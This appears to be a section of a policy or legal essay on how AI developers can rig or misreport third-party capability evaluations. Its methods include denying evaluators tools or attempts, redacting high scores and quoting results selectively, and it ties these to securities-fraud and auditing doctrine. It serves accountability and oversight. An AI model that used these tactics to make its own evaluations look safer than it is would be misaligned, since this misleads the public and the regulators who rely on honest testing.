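When the developer limits the evaluator's tools, attempts or time, there is usually no result yet to withhold, and the evaluator will write the later statement about the results. Any accusation against the developer therefore depends heavily on what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out (courts call such avoidance *wilful blindness*).

The leading American case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), reproduced by FindLaw, also involved a commissioned report. A Hong Kong company called Pentalpha bought a French rival's deep fryer and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him the fryer was a copy. The lawyer missed the rival's American patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. As far as the opinion shows, he reported his findings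 honestly, but Pentalpha had undermined his investigation by not telling him about the copying.

The Supreme Court held that Pentalpha's wilful blindness could count as knowledge. It saw no reason for the company's president to hide the copying from the lawyer except to create "plausible deniability". The Court said that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. Knowing of a risk and not caring is not enough.

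Suppose a developer's engineers believe the model would probably score above 50% with tools, and managers deny the evaluator tools for that reason. Both conditions seem to be met. They are not met if the managers were worried about the security of the evaluator's computers, or if nobody thought about tools. But security is an easy excuse, so it would help to know whether the developer gave outsiders tools in tests it expected to go well.

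Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that wilful blindness "is not knowledge", since a person may think something highly probable and still conclude that it isn't so. This objection has some force for AI, where engineers often guess wrongly about what a model can do. Even where the doctrine applies, it establishes only knowledge. A claimant must still show a misleading statement or a duty to disclose, and a developer that never ran a test has no result to withhold, however strongly it suspected what the test would show.

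### Redacting the report

Suppose instead that the developer lets the evaluator run the evaluation as it chooses. The evaluator's draft contains both scores, and the developer removes the 61% as confidential. The developer has plainly withheld a bad result. If the published report doesn't indicate that a score was removed, the remaining 12% is also a half-truth, which raises the question of whether the developer or the evaluator is responsible for it.

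For investors suing under Rule 10b-5(b), the answer comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* (2011). An investment adviser had helped prepare prospectuses suggesting that the mutual funds it managed would curb *market timing*, a trading strategy that harms a fund's other investors. New York's attorney general then alleged that the adviser's parent company had secretly arranged to permit the strategy. The parent's shares fell by nearly a quarter, and its shareholders sued.

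The Court held, by five votes to four, that the adviser had not "made" the statements, because the funds were legally separate and controlled what their prospectuses said. The maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority" over its content and whether and how to communicate it. The Court compared anyone else who helps with the statement to a speechwriter, who may draft every line of a speech that somebody else delivers. It added that attributing a statement to a party is normally strong evidence that this party alone made it.

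If a report is published in the evaluator's name, under a contract that gives the evaluator editorial control, it is therefore probably the evaluator's statement alone. As a result, the more independent the evaluator is, the harder it is for investors to hold the developer responsible for what the report leaves out. A developer that must approve the whole text, as in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, looks more like the maker of the statement. But an evaluator can refuse to publish, so each side has a veto, and *Janus* doesn't settle which side has ultimate authority when both do.

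The evaluator is in an especially bad position because it knows about the 61%. If it publishes the 12% without marking the redaction, it may be knowingly telling a half-truth that the developer arranged. It can protect itself by telling readers that the redaction affects its conclusions, or by refusing to publish.

In the versions where the evaluator never sees a 61%, possibly nobody is liable under Rule 10b-5(b), because the only person who intends to deceive isn't the speaker. Langevoort criticized *Janus* for allowing this in *Lies Without Liars?* (2013). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can pursue people who help others break the rule, but only if someone else has broken it, and an honest evaluator has not. Langevoort also listed deception aimed at auditors, rather than directly at investors, among the questions that *Janus* left open. A developer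 that keeps its 61% from an evaluator raises much the same question.

### Quoting the report

The Supreme Court partly closed this gap in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019). Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed two prospective investors that a waste-to-energy company had $10 million in "confirmed assets", though he knew the company had recently put its total assets at less than $400,000. His boss had supplied and approved the text, so Lorenzo had not made the statements under *Janus*. The Court held that he had still broken other parts of Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices, by knowingly spreading false statements with intent to defraud.

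The Court's reasoning expressly covers an honest speaker. If the maker of a false statement didn't intend to deceive, someone who knowingly spreads it can't be guilty of helping the maker commit fraud, so that person must be liable directly or not at all. A developer that knows of the 61% and sends the evaluator's honest report to investors, intending to deceive them, would be in much the same position as Lorenzo. Unlike Lorenzo's figure, the 12% is true, but the Court referred to "false or misleading" statements, which seems to include half-truths.

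The developer will often describe the result in its own words. If it writes in its system card, "An independent evaluator found 12%, below our threshold", it is the maker of that statement, and *Janus* doesn't protect it. *Lorenzo* matters more when the developer passes on the report without comment. If the evaluator publishes the report and the developer never mentions it, neither case helps investors much, unless a court treats the rigged scope as some other form of fraud.

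A company can also become responsible for an outsider's statement by linking to it. The SEC's 2008 guidance, published on GovInfo, applies the antifraud rules to statements "made by, or attributable to," a company. According to Mondaq's *SEC guidance on the use of company web sites*, a linked document is attributable to the company if the company was involved in preparing the information (*entanglement*) or endorsed or approved it, even implicitly (*adoption*). A developer that helped design the test might be entangled with the report, and one that linked to it under the words "independent confirmation" would probably have adopted it. It is doubtful how far entanglement still applies in private lawsuits after *Janus*, since the adviser in that case had been heavily involved in the prospectuses.

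A developer can reduce the risk by explaining why it provides the link, as Ropes & Gray's *SEC provides guidance on the use of company web sites* (2008) advises companies to do. "This report covers one attempt at each task without tools" would be a good explanation, but a developer that knew of the 61% figure would still be withholding it.

Quoting selectively is riskier. *M&A Disclosure* (Jenkins, 2025) describes a case in which Avalara told shareholders that an advisory firm had recommended its sale, but allegedly left out warnings in the same report. A federal appeals court allowed this part of the shareholders' lawsuit to proceed. The firm had recommended the sale, but reducing its report to simple approval could still mislead. The fact that somebody else had made some of the warnings public wasn't a complete defense. So if an evaluator writes "12%, but the developer allowed us no tools",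 and the system card quotes only "12%", the developer can't safely rely on readers finding the original. The decision is unpublished and doesn't bind later courts, and it concerned shareholder votes, where the rules are stricter than for a typical system card.

Customers may also care who paid for an evaluation. The Federal Trade Commission's guides on endorsements tell advertisers to disclose financial ties that would affect how people weigh an endorsement. A developer that advertises a paid evaluator's finding might therefore have to disclose the payment, even if the finding is sound.

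### Auditors and credit-rating agencies

Companies have long paid the auditors who check their accounts. Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and since the 1970s the borrowers, or *issuers*, have paid for most ratings.

The most useful rule for AI comes from auditing. If a client significantly restricts the evidence its auditor can examine, American auditing standards ordinarily require the auditor to decline to give an opinion. An auditor in the position of the evaluator with no tools would therefore not have issued a reassuring report. AI evaluators can adopt a similar rule voluntarily, but no general law requires them to.

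Auditors also face more legal risk than AI evaluators. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, an accountant who consents to being named as having certified part of a registration statement can be liable to investors for that part, though a reasonable investigation is a defence. The same section covers engineers and other professionals, so it might apply to an AI evaluator that let a developer use its report when selling shares to the public.

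In November 2025 a federal appeals court made claims against auditors harder to win by ruling in *Hunt v. PwC* that an auditor's certification is an opinion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that filed a brief in the case, says the ruling protects accountants who sincerely held their opinion. That slightly overstates the protection, because under *Omnicare* a sincere opinion can still mislead readers about the work behind it. An auditor who skipped work that readers would expect might still be liable.

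Rating agencies had more protection for longer. They argued that ratings were opinions about the future, protected by free-speech law, and from 1982 an SEC rule exempted the main agencies from Section 11. Congress abolished the exemption in 2010, after many highly rated mortgage securities failed in the financial crisis. The agencies then refused to let issuers include ratings in registration statements. The SEC allowed issuers of asset-backed securities to leave the ratings out, so investors got less information in those documents. AI evaluators that faced heavy liability might similarly forbid developers to quote them.

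Rating agencies have still sometimes had to pay out over bad ratings. In 2015 Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle American claims that it had misled investors about the independence of its ratings. The year before, an Australian appeal court had held the agency liable to local councils that lost money on a complicated financial product it had given a top rating. The bank that created the product had paid for the rating, and the agency had accepted an important figure from the bank without properly checking it. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake if it relies on the developer's description of the model.

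*Agency liability theory satisfies “commercial advertising or promotion” requirement* (2023) describes a lawsuit by Ariix, a nutritional supplement company, against the publisher of a supplement guide. Ariix alleged that a competitor had secretly funded the guide to obtain its top rating. A federal appeals court had already found it plausible that the guide was commercial speech containing statements of fact that could support a lawsuit. Ariix's claims are only allegations, but the case suggests that a publisher can't count on the label "independent guide" to protect it from a lawsuit.

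### The case that the distinction collapses

One argument against the distinction starts from Staufer and colleagues' warning that even a rigorous evaluation can be "actively misleading" when reported selectively. They also note that companies have strong incentives to game audits. They are mainly concerned with reporting, but the argument could extend to the design of the test.

The developer largely decides whether the score will be 12% or 61% by deciding whether the evaluator has tools and repeated attempts. Refusing the tools keeps the 61% from the public about as effectively as deleting it would, and also makes the 12% misleading. On this view, "withholding" and "misleading exculpation" describe the same act. Distinguishing them may even help the developer escape blame. It can answer the charge of withholding by saying that it has no other result, and the charge of misleading the public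 by pointing out that somebody else wrote the report.

Navaie (2026) provides some support in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, arguing that a safety claim should have to survive "severe tests". The bare test is not severe, since nine in ten dangerous models would pass it in this example. If readers ignored all such tests, it would matter little whether a developer had withheld the stronger result or prevented anybody from obtaining it, because the public would have no good evidence of safety either way.

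This argument is too broad, because every test has limits. A test that gives a model ten attempts doesn't show what it could do with a hundred, and even a hundred wouldn't show what it could do after further training. If every limit counted as a hidden result, every evaluation would be a whitewash, and the word would no longer distinguish a dishonest developer from a careful one with a finite budget. Counting only the limits chosen to keep the score down could solve this problem, but it would bring back the questions of what the developer knew and why it acted, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

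### The case that it survives

The argument for keeping the distinction is that the two acts still break different rules and require different proof and remedies. Most developers have no legal duty to commission a strong test, but they must not mislead customers. If the law treated an unrun test as a withheld result, developers would in effect have a duty to run any test that might turn out badly, and that duty would have no clear limit.

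The proof required also differs. If the developer already had the 61% result, an investigator needs to find one dated file, but if nobody ran the stronger test, the investigator has to prove what managers expected and why they refused the tools. To remedy the omission, a company can publish an existing result in an afternoon, but someone still has to run a missing test, perhaps on a version of the model that the developer has since replaced. Correcting a misleading sentence may require no new result.

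Disclosure provides the clearest evidence that the two acts are separate, because it can correct a misleading report without releasing a withheld result. Suppose the evaluator's report opens with "The developer allowed us one attempt and no tools, so this score is weak evidence of what the model can do." In the version where nobody has the 61%, this sentence removes the false impression and nothing is withheld. In the version where the developer has the 61%, the sentence makes the report much less misleading, but the developer is still withholding the 61%.

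A disclosed limit can even make readers more suspicious than they were before the test. Suppose developers deny tools for 80% of dangerous models, because they suspect what the tools would reveal, but for only 20% of harmless ones. A reader who knows about the restriction should then multiply the odds of danger by four, which raises the estimate from 48% to 79%. If developers denied tools equally often for both kinds of model, the estimate would stay at 48%. A developer with something to hide therefore has a reason to leave the restriction out of the report.

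Disclosing a limitation can correct a misleading score only if readers notice the disclosure. The SEC's guidance endorses the *buried facts* doctrine, under which a disclosure can be misleading if important information is hidden in a footnote or appendix. Under the same guidance, a summary doesn't automatically violate the doctrine by leaving something out. A limitation disclosed on page 140 of an evaluator's report may therefore not correct a headline score of 12%, and people who see only the headline won't see it.

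Evaluators are fairly good at admitting general limitations but poor at describing the conditions that a developer controls. Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports on a scale of 0 to 2, including seven from METR, Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes. Those seven averaged 1.7 for discussing limitations but only 0.4 for describing the evaluators' access and resources. All seven scored zero on "integrity", which covers how the auditors were chosen and who paid them. The grades measure only what the reports disclosed, and they predate the agreements of November 2026, which let evaluators say more. But at the time, disclosing limits did little to correct misleading results.

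### Evidence deliberately not produced

An intermediate view keeps both categories and adds a third for evidence that the developer deliberately avoided creating. This would cover a test that the developer could reasonably have run or allowed, expected to turn out badly, and prevented for that reason. The idea draws on Katz's concept of concerted ignorance and on the rule in *Global-Tech*, but treating it as a separate category of misconduct in AI evaluations is a proposal, not existing law.

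Its main advantage is that the three things can occur separately, as some variations on the example show:

| What happens | Result withheld? | Statement misleads? | Evidence deliberately not produced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer denies tools for genuine security reasons, and the report says so at the top | No | No | No |
| The developer denies tools to avoid a high score, and the report states the limit at the top | No | Probably not | Yes |
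| The developer denies tools to avoid a high score, and the report doesn't mention the limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| The evaluator gets 61%, the developer redacts it, and the report marks the gap | Yes | Probably not | No |
| The developer already has the 61%, denies tools to avoid a second one, and quotes only "12%" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The case for the third category depends on the second row. Readers know about the limit and nobody is hiding a result, so the developer has done nothing wrong under the original two categories. But it has deliberately prevented everyone, including itself, from learning whether the model is dangerous.

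One good objection is that the category has to depend on motive, which is hard to prove, because a developer leaves almost every conceivable test undone. Navaie's pilot study of ten AI safety papers found that none cited independent verification of its main claim, but it would be absurd to conclude that all ten teams were afraid of the answer. Nine of the ten papers discussed their remaining uncertainty. Another good objection is that punishing developers for what they expected might teach staff not to write their expectations down, or not to form any. Kennedy's complaint about treating suspicion as knowledge applies here too.

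These objections count more against making the third category a general legal offence than against using it to judge an evaluation. It seems worth adding for judging evaluations, provided that people apply it only where there is evidence of the developer's reasons. The original two categories are still needed because they concern what readers are told. When nobody has run a test, readers may either hear nothing or get a reassuring statement that obscures the gap, and it still matters which.

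Evaluators can create much of the evidence themselves by asking in writing for the tools and attempts they need. If the developer refuses, it has to give a reason or visibly decline to. An evaluator with the right to publish refusals, as Transluce has in its pilot with OpenAI, can then let readers judge. An evaluator can also test the reason by offering a way around it. For example, if the developer is worried about the security of the evaluator's computers, the evaluator could offer to watch while the developer runs the stronger test on its own machines. If the developer refuses this too, it will find it harder to explain why nobody has run the test.
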